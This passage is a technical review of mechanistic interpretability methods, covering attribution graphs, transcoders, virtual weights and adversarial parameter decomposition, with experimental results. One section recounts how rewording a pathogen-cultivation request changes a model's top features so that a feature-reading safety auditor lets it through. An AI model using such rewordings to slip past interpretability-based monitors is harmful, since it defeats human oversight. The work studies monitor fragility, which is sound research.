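Another proposed repair, the sparse mixture of linear transforms, changes what a unit of the substitute is. Each unit is a matrix with a gate $g_k(x)$, and only a few gates are open on any input:

$$\hat y=\sum_k g_k(x)\,M_k\,x$$

This suits ReLU layers because, for a fixed set of active neurons, such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. It also makes memorising less advantageous. At $p$, a unit that copies the first three entries is penalised no more than one that outputs the stored answer, and the copying unit has the right Jacobian if its gate stays constant nearby. However, a unit no longer writes along a single direction. Its effect on a later feature $j$ is $g_k(x)\,e_j^{\top}M_k\,x$, which depends on the whole input vector, so a single fixed virtual weight cannot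 describe the connection.

### Perturbing the substitute and the original

For a real language model, nobody has a list of the correct neurons to compare with, so Ameisen and colleagues measure mechanistic faithfulness by perturbing the model and checking whether the effects match those in the substitute.

They first tested whether a feature's influence in an attribution graph predicts how much the original model's output changes when they ablate the feature. Influence was a much better predictor than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output. They then took pairs of features and compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one with how much the later one changed when they ablated the earlier one. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. An attribution graph is thus a fairly good guide to which experiments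 are worth running.

A stricter test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1-0.8^2=0.36$, however well the vectors' lengths match. At that layer, the replacement model therefore gets the size of the effect roughly right, and most of the error is in its direction.

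Over more layers, the local replacement model gradually gets worse at predicting the direction of a perturbation's effect, and it can get the size very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible. If a perturbation doubles the length of the residual stream vector, the original model's next normalisation step divides by the doubled length, while the local replacement model still divides by the old one.

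Larger CLTs were no more faithful to the original model, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs better and produced more complete graphs. The direction of effects was about as accurate at every CLT size, with signs of getting slightly worse as size increased, and errors in the magnitude of effects grew. Better reconstruction and more complete graphs are therefore not evidence of greater faithfulness.

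These results matter most for long paths through a graph, where a claim about the answer depends on many layers of propagation. The interventions in the case studies were a less strict test, since they mostly checked whether later features rose or fell. Graphs also show only active features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore omits the "can't answer" features, even though it is important that they stay off. Researchers found them by comparing that question with one about an unknown name, but they have no general way to find the relevant inactive features among millions.

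### Networks with known parts

Researchers can check a substitute network more directly on a task whose mechanism is already known. In GPT-2 small, Goodfire compared its CLT features for predicting a war's final year with the neurons that earlier research had found. From the graph for a war that began in 1711, it selected the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely answers. It then ran about a hundred starting years through the model to see which final years each feature promoted.

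Many of the features favoured later years, but they divided the task differently from the neurons. The feature with the strongest edge to the answer "18" promoted endings above 12, and especially above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another influential feature hindered the task by promoting low numbers when the starting year was below 27. A third promoted even endings after odd starting years, and in ordinary text it was active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

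For some features, the two usual ways of choosing a label gave different results. The passages that most activated the "18" feature suggested it picks out the largest year in a series, but its measured effects on the answer showed almost no comparison between years. Goodfire suggests that a feature may have a different effect in isolation than it does alongside others. Several crude features could together produce a correct comparison.

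The replication supports the claim that CLTs find relevant parts without the laborious experiments the original research required, but it gives little support to the claim that those parts belong to the original model. It can't refute that second claim either, because the neuron-level account is incomplete and Goodfire used a single prompt to choose which CLT features to examine.

The language model that Korznikov and colleagues built with sparse MLP layers removes the first of these difficulties, since its true units are its neurons. A reference is only useful for judging interpretability if people can understand it, so they had GPT-4o mini describe 100 random neurons and use the descriptions to predict where each would be active. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model's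 circuits were also small. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons alone gave "eat" 95% of its original probability. For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached that level.

The transcoder trained on this model reproduced the middle layer's output almost perfectly, but its vectors matched the true ones only roughly. Their average similarity was 0.709, and two vectors with that similarity share only about half of their squared length. Rare neurons may explain some of the gap, because they count as much as common ones in the average similarity but hardly affect the output error.

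Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense layer, with an eighth as many neurons, to imitate the sparse one. Its output error was 0.078. About 150 of the sparse neurons accounted for most of each dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. The two layers thus produced similar outputs on real text through different mechanisms, and the dense layer's neurons were polysemantic, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. A more demanding test for transcoders would be to train one on the dense layer and see whether it recovers the sparse neurons.

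### A formal argument against current substitutes

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider inputs chosen to mislead the substitute. They imagine a safety auditor who reads a model's most active features to decide which requests to block. A request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for the biological meaning of "culture". After a slight rewording, the top features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

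Their first premise is that a substitute's features are informative about a model only if the substitute computes what the model computes, including on adversarial inputs. They consider it insufficient to correct the errors separately for each prompt, as attribution graphs do, because the aim was to capture a mechanism that works on all prompts. Their second premise is that if a model is robust to rewording, a faithful substitute should keep its dominant features when a sentence is rephrased without changing its meaning.

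They then measured how many features existing substitutes keep. For each layer, they compared the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording, using the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 20 that share ten features score $10/30\approx0.33$. The smallest change replaced one word with a synonym from the WordNet database, and the largest had a language model rephrase the sentence. These are averages over layers:

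| Model | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rephrased | SAE, one synonym | SAE, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Ladner and Althoff write that almost all dominant features change when the input is rephrased. That is true of the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE, where the score fell to 0.05, but in an average transcoder layer, 9 to 14 of the 20 dominant features stayed dominant after a full rephrasing. These scores cover only the rewordings they tried, and an attacker might find others that lower the scores further.

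The formal part of the work concerns the substitute's error. Let $\mathcal H$ be a continuous set of inputs to a layer that surrounds the activations of the original sentence and its rewordings. A transcoder is $\delta$-equivalent to the layer on this set if

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(h)-\text{TC}(h)\rVert_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every } h\in\mathcal H$$

so that no entry of the output is ever wrong by more than $\delta$. Testing examples can't establish this for infinitely many inputs. Ladner and Althoff use a neural network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole region. A search for bad inputs gives a lower limit on the worst error, and the verifier proves an upper one. In GPT-2, both limits rose in the later layers, so loose proofs are not the reason for the rise.

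The proof bounds the error of a particular SAE or transcoder, at one layer, over one set of inputs, so it does not show that faithful substitutes are impossible. Retraining an SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 to reduce its worst-case error lowered the proven bound by about 90%, with only 13.9 features active on average. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive.

Verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so the proofs use a separate set for each layer, made from the activations of sampled rewordings and all the blends between them. Some of those blends may not correspond to any sentence. The error is also measured as an absolute distance, and activations tend to grow with depth, which could account for part of the increase in error in later layers.

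A defender of transcoders would mainly reject the premise about rewording or deny that it applies here, since it covers only robust models. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the original model's predicted next token in 21% of cases, and a faithful substitute has to change when the model does. Ladner and Althoff accept this and attribute the poor survival of features after retraining to the model's own fragility. Many features should change even if the prediction doesn't, because features in early layers respond to particular words. Feature splitting can also move a concept from one narrow feature to another with nearly the same meaning, which the Jaccard index counts as a complete loss.

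*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) examines circuits that researchers find without a substitute network, by intervening on the original model's components. It reports that these circuits also vary greatly when the researchers paraphrase the prompts or resample the data. Some of the instability therefore has causes other than transcoders.

The formal definition also compares only outputs, so it is weaker than the word "mechanism" suggests. The substitute $2\,\text{ReLU}(x)-x$ is equivalent to the original absolute-value layer with $\delta=0$, even though switching off its unit has a different effect from switching off a unit in the original. None of these objections helps the auditor, who needs features that stay the same when the input is reworded, regardless of which network causes them to change.

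### From one prompt to all prompts

Interference makes it hard to get a general account of the model by reading the virtual weights directly, instead of one prompt's attribution graph. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.04$, but among the 604 million pairs of features in two of its layers, chance alone would produce some values above 0.2. Trained features aren't random, but they also have to share a limited space. A strong connection between two features has no effect on the model if they are never active together.

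In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game. Many of the connected features had no apparent relation to games. They then reweighted each connection by how active the earlier feature $i$ tends to be when the later feature $j$ is active:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb E[z_i\,z_j]}{\mathbb E[z_j]}\;V_{ij}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. It changes a virtual weight of 2 to 0 if the two features are never active together, and a virtual weight of 0.1 to 0.5 if the earlier feature has an average activation of 5 in the relevant contexts. Many more of the game feature's top connections made sense when ranked by TWERA.

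The correction can push very small virtual weights to the top of the list, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together rather than on the model's weights. It also misses inhibition, because if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together and their connection gets a score of zero.

Restricting the range of inputs is another way to reduce interference. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 possible additions of two numbers below 100. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable. For example, features for 6+9 and 7+8 both fed features for answers ending in 5. The resulting general circuit resembled the graph for 36+59, which is good evidence that the graph described more than that one sum.

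In May 2026, Anthropic tested whether reweighted connections could predict a feature's effects better than the usual descriptions. Two CLT features both responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. Their connections explained the difference, since the first led to later features for naming colours and the second to later features for writing colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green, suppressing the second feature made the model give the code for blue.

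A repeat of the comparison used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different information. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it | 0.457 |
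| Passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, though the researchers had chosen features that those descriptions could not easily separate. Connections to later features helped modestly, and the sample was small, at ten groups. The experiment still shows that corrected virtual weights contain information about what a feature does on prompts that nobody has traced.

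### Which weights matter in a one-layer model

Unused connections in a large model look like interference, but proving that they are requires measuring each one's effect on the model's performance. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, did this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, added an error term so that the outputs matched exactly, and wrote out all of the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

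They measured two properties of a weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight that adds the amounts $a$ to the scores of the possible next tokens, this is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for each token and the average runs over a large sample of text. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.5 and leaves the others alone. The variance is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, so the effectiveness is 0.125. Adding 3 to a token with probability 0.001 gives only about 0.0045, because the other paths in the model have already ruled that token out.

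A weight's helpfulness is how much removing it raises the prediction loss, on average. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness because removing it lowers the loss.

For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse, and it persists because it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

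This example concerns a direct path from an input token to an output token, so it does not depend on a transcoder. Interference therefore occurs in the model itself and is not just a product of badly learned features.

Large virtual weights sometimes make sense. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they linked the feature to Chinese characters and punctuation. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights promoted Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved these weights down the ranking, but some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

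Another feature was active on line breaks in program code. Attention to earlier code switched it on there, while negative weights from spaces and other blank tokens, which had the most effect, kept it off at those tokens. The feature's largest positive weights came from token positions, but a second set of position weights, acting through attention, almost exactly cancelled them. Someone who read only the largest weights would have wrongly concluded that the feature responds to position in the text.

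In a sample of 1,111 weights from across the model, the most effective were all helpful, and the best of them outweighed any harmful weight at least tenfold. Helpful and harmful weights mixed in the middle of the range. Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective:

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
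| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The model's loss had been about 3.3 at the end of training, so about 85% of the virtual weights were nearly dispensable. The remaining 15% still amount to about 50 million weights, about 17 times the original model's parameter count. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly the original's parameter count, the model performed much worse.

A perfect test for interference would probably not make the description short enough either. In another random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, or about eight million, and preserving 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates ignore any effects that come only from removing many weights together.

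Turner and colleagues conclude that the problem is the choice of units. The same computation might need far fewer connections if its units were, for example, languages or parts of speech instead of single tokens. The transcoder still had several polysemantic features, and the attention heads were probably polysemantic too. They also note that each virtual weight is a product of the transformer's own matrices, so removing one doesn't correspond to any edit of the original parameters.

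## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights into parts that sum to the original weights, instead of training a transcoder to imitate the network's layers. The network should need only a few of the parts for any given input. The original architecture can run any combination of the parts as its weights, so a researcher can test a claim about a part by removing it.

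The three arrows from the superposition example show what such a split looks like. Suppose a matrix takes the strengths of concepts A, B and C and stores them in two dimensions:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}=w_A e_A^{\top}+w_B e_B^{\top}+w_C e_C^{\top}$$

where $e_A=(1,0,0)$, $e_B=(0,1,0)$ and $e_C=(0,0,1)$. Each term is a rank-one matrix, which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. If only concept A is present, the other two terms multiply the input by zero, so removing them changes nothing. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one terms, would give only two terms here, and at least two of the three concepts would need both. The columns of a real weight matrix don't correspond to known concepts, so training has to find the terms.

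### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Each APD component is a complete set of weights for the whole network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, keeps the $k$ components with the highest estimates, and trains their sum to match the network's output. It also penalises

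$$\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l})$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is component $c$'s share of weight matrix $l$, and $s_c(x)$ is 1 if the component is active on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty favours components that occupy few layers and use few directions within them. In practice, training uses a smooth substitute for the rank.

APD recovered the known mechanisms of small test networks, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems that kept it from going further. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. Researchers have to choose $k$ before they know how many mechanisms the network uses, and a wrong choice spoils the result. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component entirely.

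Their method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), reduces the memory cost by splitting each matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l\approx\sum_c U^l_c\,(V^l_c)^{\top}$$

The subcomponent reads the direction $V^l_c$ and writes the direction $U^l_c$. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, these two vectors contain 3,840 numbers in total, compared with about 2.4 million in the full matrix. As with the arrows, there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has dimensions.

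SPD also replaces the gradients and the fixed $k$ with a learned prediction. A second network, trained at the same time, gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for the current input. A value of 0 predicts that removing any fraction of the subcomponent will leave the output unchanged, and a value of 1 predicts that the model needs all of it. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random mask:

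$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad r_c\text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

For example, if $g_c=0.2$, the mask falls between 0.2 and 1. The masked network has to match the original's output, while a penalty on the importances pushes as many of them as possible towards zero. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models used for APD, and in harder ones that APD could not handle.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers. The original importance network processed each token separately, so it might have given both uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" the same importance. The adapted network also attends to the other tokens. In a two-layer toy transformer that learned to find an earlier token and copy the one after it, SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit.

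Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing a few subcomponents in the first MLP layer made the model much less likely to predict the right sport for one athlete and had little effect on unrelated facts. But two sentences use only a small part of the model, and training could turn the unused weights into a new circuit that gives the same answers. They tried to prevent this by replacing random subsets of the matrices, so that the new parts had to work alongside the original ones.

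### Why parts must be removable in any combination

Suppose that, on some input, component A adds 3 to the score of a possible next token and component B subtracts 3.

| Components kept | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | −3 |

When two components cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant parts together would allow both to be discarded. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) considers both important because removing only one changes the output. It requires that the unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.

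Without this requirement, a decomposition could be a lookup table. Someone could invent one component per training text, each of which produces the right output for that text by itself, and add a last component to make the sum equal the original weights. Keeping only the component for the current text would reproduce every output, even though building the table requires no knowledge of the network's internals. The requirement rules this out because the components for other texts must not degrade the output when left in place. It also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one text and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should still work on both.

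Random masks test the requirement only weakly. If there are 100 pairs like A and B, but each component adds or subtracts just 0.1, random masks typically change the score by about 0.4, because the errors mostly average out. Keeping every positive component and removing every negative one changes it by 10. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions of language models with random masks alone, an optimiser could choose masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

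### The adversarial method

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) therefore adds a second set of masks. An optimiser, the adversary, adjusts the values $r_c$ to make the masked model differ from the original as much as possible. It can't touch a subcomponent with an importance of 1, whose mask is always 1. The loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the adversary's masks | Makes unimportant parts removable even in bad combinations |
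| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Covers typical combinations and keeps early training from stalling |
| Importance minimality | $\lvert g_c\rvert^p$, averaged over tokens and summed over subcomponents | Limits how many parts each token needs |
| Frequency minimality | The same quantity, multiplied for each subcomponent by $\log_2(1+\sum\lvert g_c\rvert^p)$ | Separates unrelated mechanisms |
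| Delta penalty | The squared difference between $W^l$ and the sum of its subcomponents | Makes the parts sum to the original weights |

The sum inside the logarithm runs over all tokens in the batch. Both reconstruction terms use the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are equal. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the penalty comes closer to a count of important subcomponents. An extra component, $\Delta^l$, contains the part of a matrix that the subcomponents don't capture. Its importance is always zero, so the adversary can remove it too.

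The frequency term is needed because even a rank-one matrix can combine two mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents that performed one function when the value they read was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Suppose such a subcomponent is fully important on 500 of 1,000 tokens, and splitting it would give two subcomponents, each fully important on 250. The importance penalty is 0.5 either way. The frequency penalty is $0.5\log_2 501\approx4.48$ before the split and $2\times0.25\log_2 251\approx3.99$ after it, so training favours the split.

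An adversary with complete freedom over the masks would make good decompositions fail. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms add small amounts of interference that normally cancel out, but the adversary could keep only the interference that pushes in one direction. VPD therefore makes it harder to tailor the masks to a single text, by carrying the adversary's choices over from one batch to the next during training and using the same choices for every text in a batch during evaluation.

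### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, but the decomposition used only about 10,000. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at each token position.

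The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts of the decomposition. The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute that it had used when it reached the same loss.

| Weights used | Prediction loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
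| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Causal importances as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model reached after less than a tenth of its training. Much of what the model learned later is therefore missing. Random masks give a lower loss because they leave, on average, half of each unimportant subcomponent in place.

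The decomposition also matches the original model less closely when the adversary has more optimisation steps. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore essential to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness a decomposition needs, but suggest that it should at least withstand the ablations that researchers are likely to perform.

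Each subcomponent also has an ordinary activation, which measures how strongly the current input matches the direction it reads. Goodfire points out that decomposing the weights therefore also decomposes the activations. A subcomponent can have a high activation but a low importance, because a later part of the model may cancel its effect. To compare readability, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several passages on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

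### Feature splitting and the comparison with transcoders

VPD should resist feature splitting because any narrow parts not in use have to be harmless when left in place. If it replaced one rule with ten narrow ones, each able to produce the rule's whole output, a mask that left all ten in place could make the output ten times too large.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. The number in use, now defined as those active at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of live features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary, from about 4,000 to 32,000. VPD's reconstruction and sparsity hardly changed, so the stable count wasn't the result of less accurate reconstruction.

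They also looked for splits directly, by matching the output vectors of small and large dictionaries. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one match in the large one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents for VPD. This result is less convincing than the flat count because many VPD subcomponents may have had no match at all. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and even two VPD runs that differed only in their random starting values had an average best similarity of 0.48 for these vectors. The average for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way was 0.81, so VPD avoids splitting but is less consistent from run to run.

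The researchers first compared accuracy by replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD raised the prediction loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did at the same sparsity, whether the researchers measured sparsity by active units or active parameters. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final predictions and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When they repeated the test with transcoders trained to match the final predictions, VPD's lead disappeared.

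The new transcoders had a different weakness. Some learned from clean inputs, taken from the original model, and others from inputs that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in prediction loss:

| Decomposition | Tested as trained | Tested with the other kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders, inputs with errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
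| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders that work only with the errors present during training have learned to compensate for those errors as well as to imitate their layer. This makes them worse descriptions of the original layer, even when they predict text better than VPD. Transcoders trained to replace one layer at a time were more stable, raising the loss by 0.13–0.19 when used alone and by 0.56–0.99 when all four were used together.

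### Attention behaviours spread over heads

VPD decomposes attention matrices in the same way as MLP matrices, whereas activation-based methods have needed a separate design for attention. The query and key subcomponents split a head's raw attention score into pairs:

$$S^h_{t,s}=\sum_{c,c'}(V^Q_c\cdot x_t)\,\Big((U^{Q,h}_c)^{\top}R_{t-s}\,U^{K,h}_{c'}\Big)\,(V^K_{c'}\cdot x_s)$$

Here $h$ is the head, and $R_{t-s}$ is a rotation that this model uses to encode the distance between two tokens, so a pair's influence can change with distance. A subcomponent reads the same direction $V$ for every head, but the vector $U$ that it writes has a separate section for each of the layer's six heads. One subcomponent can therefore contribute to a behaviour in several heads at once.

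In the second attention layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent were important on nearly every token. In several heads, their interaction was strong at short distances and weak or negative at long ones, which would make those heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it, but removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

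This experiment is much better evidence than the sizes of the weights, because a subcomponent covers all the heads by default, and having weight in a head doesn't show that it does anything there. However, one of the heads already puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so a researcher could have recognised the behaviour from that head alone. The example therefore doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' stricter standard for attention superposition, which requires a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together.

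The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. This pair makes different heads attend to these boundaries over different distances. A more selective query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because it attends to those words through two key subcomponents. It often makes mistakes, such as linking a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

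### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to trace how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her", which it predicts with probability 0.586. They calculated new causal importances for this one prediction so that they could discard subcomponents needed only for other tokens. They were left with 150 subcomponents when the calculation required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial masks, and six when it used the importances themselves as masks.

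The six form two simple paths. Four subcomponents carry information about the princess's gender from the first MLP layer through the last attention layer to the position of "lost". The other two, in the third MLP layer, respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. This looks like a complete explanation, and the six even produce "her" when "princess" becomes "lady". The probabilities of "her" under different masks tell another story:

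| Masks | 6-part graph | 150-part graph |
|---|---|---|
| Causal importances as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts can produce the answer when almost everything else is absent, but they can't suppress the model's other paths, some of which favour different words. Their high score is a reason to doubt that they describe the model faithfully, since a faithful account should not score much higher than the model itself. The 150-part graph is more complete, but its score falls from 0.586 to 0.443 under adversarial masks, which shows that it still leaves something out.

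A similar prompt about a prince also gave a graph of six subcomponents. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only those six, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it predicts a male pronoun by default. The two larger graphs, of 150 and 160 subcomponents, shared 95 at the same positions.

In a second case, testing only with causal importances as masks would make subcomponents that the original model needs seem dispensable. For the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second attention layer's output subcomponents from the original model, at the position of "v", lowered this to 0.015. But when the researchers removed them from the 158-part graph and used causal importances as masks, the probability stayed close to 1. This partly answers the objection that failures under adversarial masks don't matter because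 such masks create situations that never occur in the original model.

The problem extends beyond parameter decomposition. Many methods find a circuit by removing everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains. The 11 neurons that predicted "eat" in the sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues passed this kind of test. The test can prove that a circuit is sufficient in isolation, but the full model may depend on many other parts to reach the same answer. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the problem to affect a large share of published circuits. A small circuit can still identify the main route to an answer, as the six parts do here, but its size is a poor measure of how much computation the model used.

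### From attribution graphs to computational graphs

Even the 150-part graph doesn't explain how each part computes its value from earlier ones. The edge from subcomponent $c'$ to subcomponent $c$ is

$$\text{attr}(c'\to c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\,g_{c'}$$

where $a$ is an activation and the star means that the gradient may not pass through any other subcomponent on the way. The edge reduces a relationship that may be nonlinear to one number for one prompt. Three different functions of two inputs show how much this can hide:

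| Function | Value at $a=b=1$ | Edges from $a$ and $b$ | Value at $a=b=0$ | Value at $a=b=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 5 |
| $ab$ | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 9 |
| $a+b-1$ | 1 | 1 and 1 | −1 | 5 |

On a prompt where both inputs equal 1, all three give the same attribution graph. A computational graph would show which function the model uses, so someone could calculate the output from it without running the original model. Gradients can also misrepresent the size of an effect. If an attention head already puts almost all its attention on one token, small changes to its scores have little effect, so the gradient is close to zero even when removing the input entirely would redirect the head's attention.

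Transcoders have an advantage here, because the edges into a feature are linear once attention and normalisation are frozen. VPD keeps the original neurons, so the two matrices of each MLP layer in this model still have 3,072 nonlinear units between them. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how often two subcomponents of the first matrix strongly drive the same neurons on the same tokens. Most pairs overlapped little, and many of the exceptions involved closely related subcomponents or a small group that interacted with almost everything. This suggests the interactions may be manageable, but the measure is crude and doesn't include the interactions' effect on the output.

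### Changing a model by hand

If a subcomponent is a real part of the network, editing it should have predictable effects. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on one in the third MLP layer that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They kept the direction it reads but replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

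They compared this with LoRA, a common way to adapt a model by training a small low-rank addition to its weights. A LoRA trained on 947 examples beat the hand edit, with a better balance between the probability of "o" and unwanted changes, both near the emoticons and in text generally. A LoRA trained on ten examples beat the hand edit near the emoticons but did worse elsewhere. The hand edit needed no examples of the desired behaviour, but it relied on a decomposition that took 400,000 training steps. The researchers picked emoticons because several subcomponents seemed to deal only with them, so other behaviours may be harder to edit.

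### Decomposing only what is needed

The forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for use on larger models. One reader doubted that transformers are sparse enough for the method. The compute required is a more immediate obstacle, since the largest model fully decomposed so far has only 28 million parameters outside its token tables.

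*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) decomposes only the parts of a model that process chosen inputs. Each matrix gets a small set of subcomponents and a catch-all component that holds the rest of its weights. The catch-all component stays in place on ordinary text, but the adversary can remove it on the chosen inputs, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it.

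Training needs the ordinary text because a few chosen inputs vary along only a few directions. Without it, the subcomponents could take arbitrary values along all other directions, and removing them would disrupt unrelated text. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this by training a version only on the chosen inputs. It reproduced the right outputs, but removing its subcomponents had large side effects.

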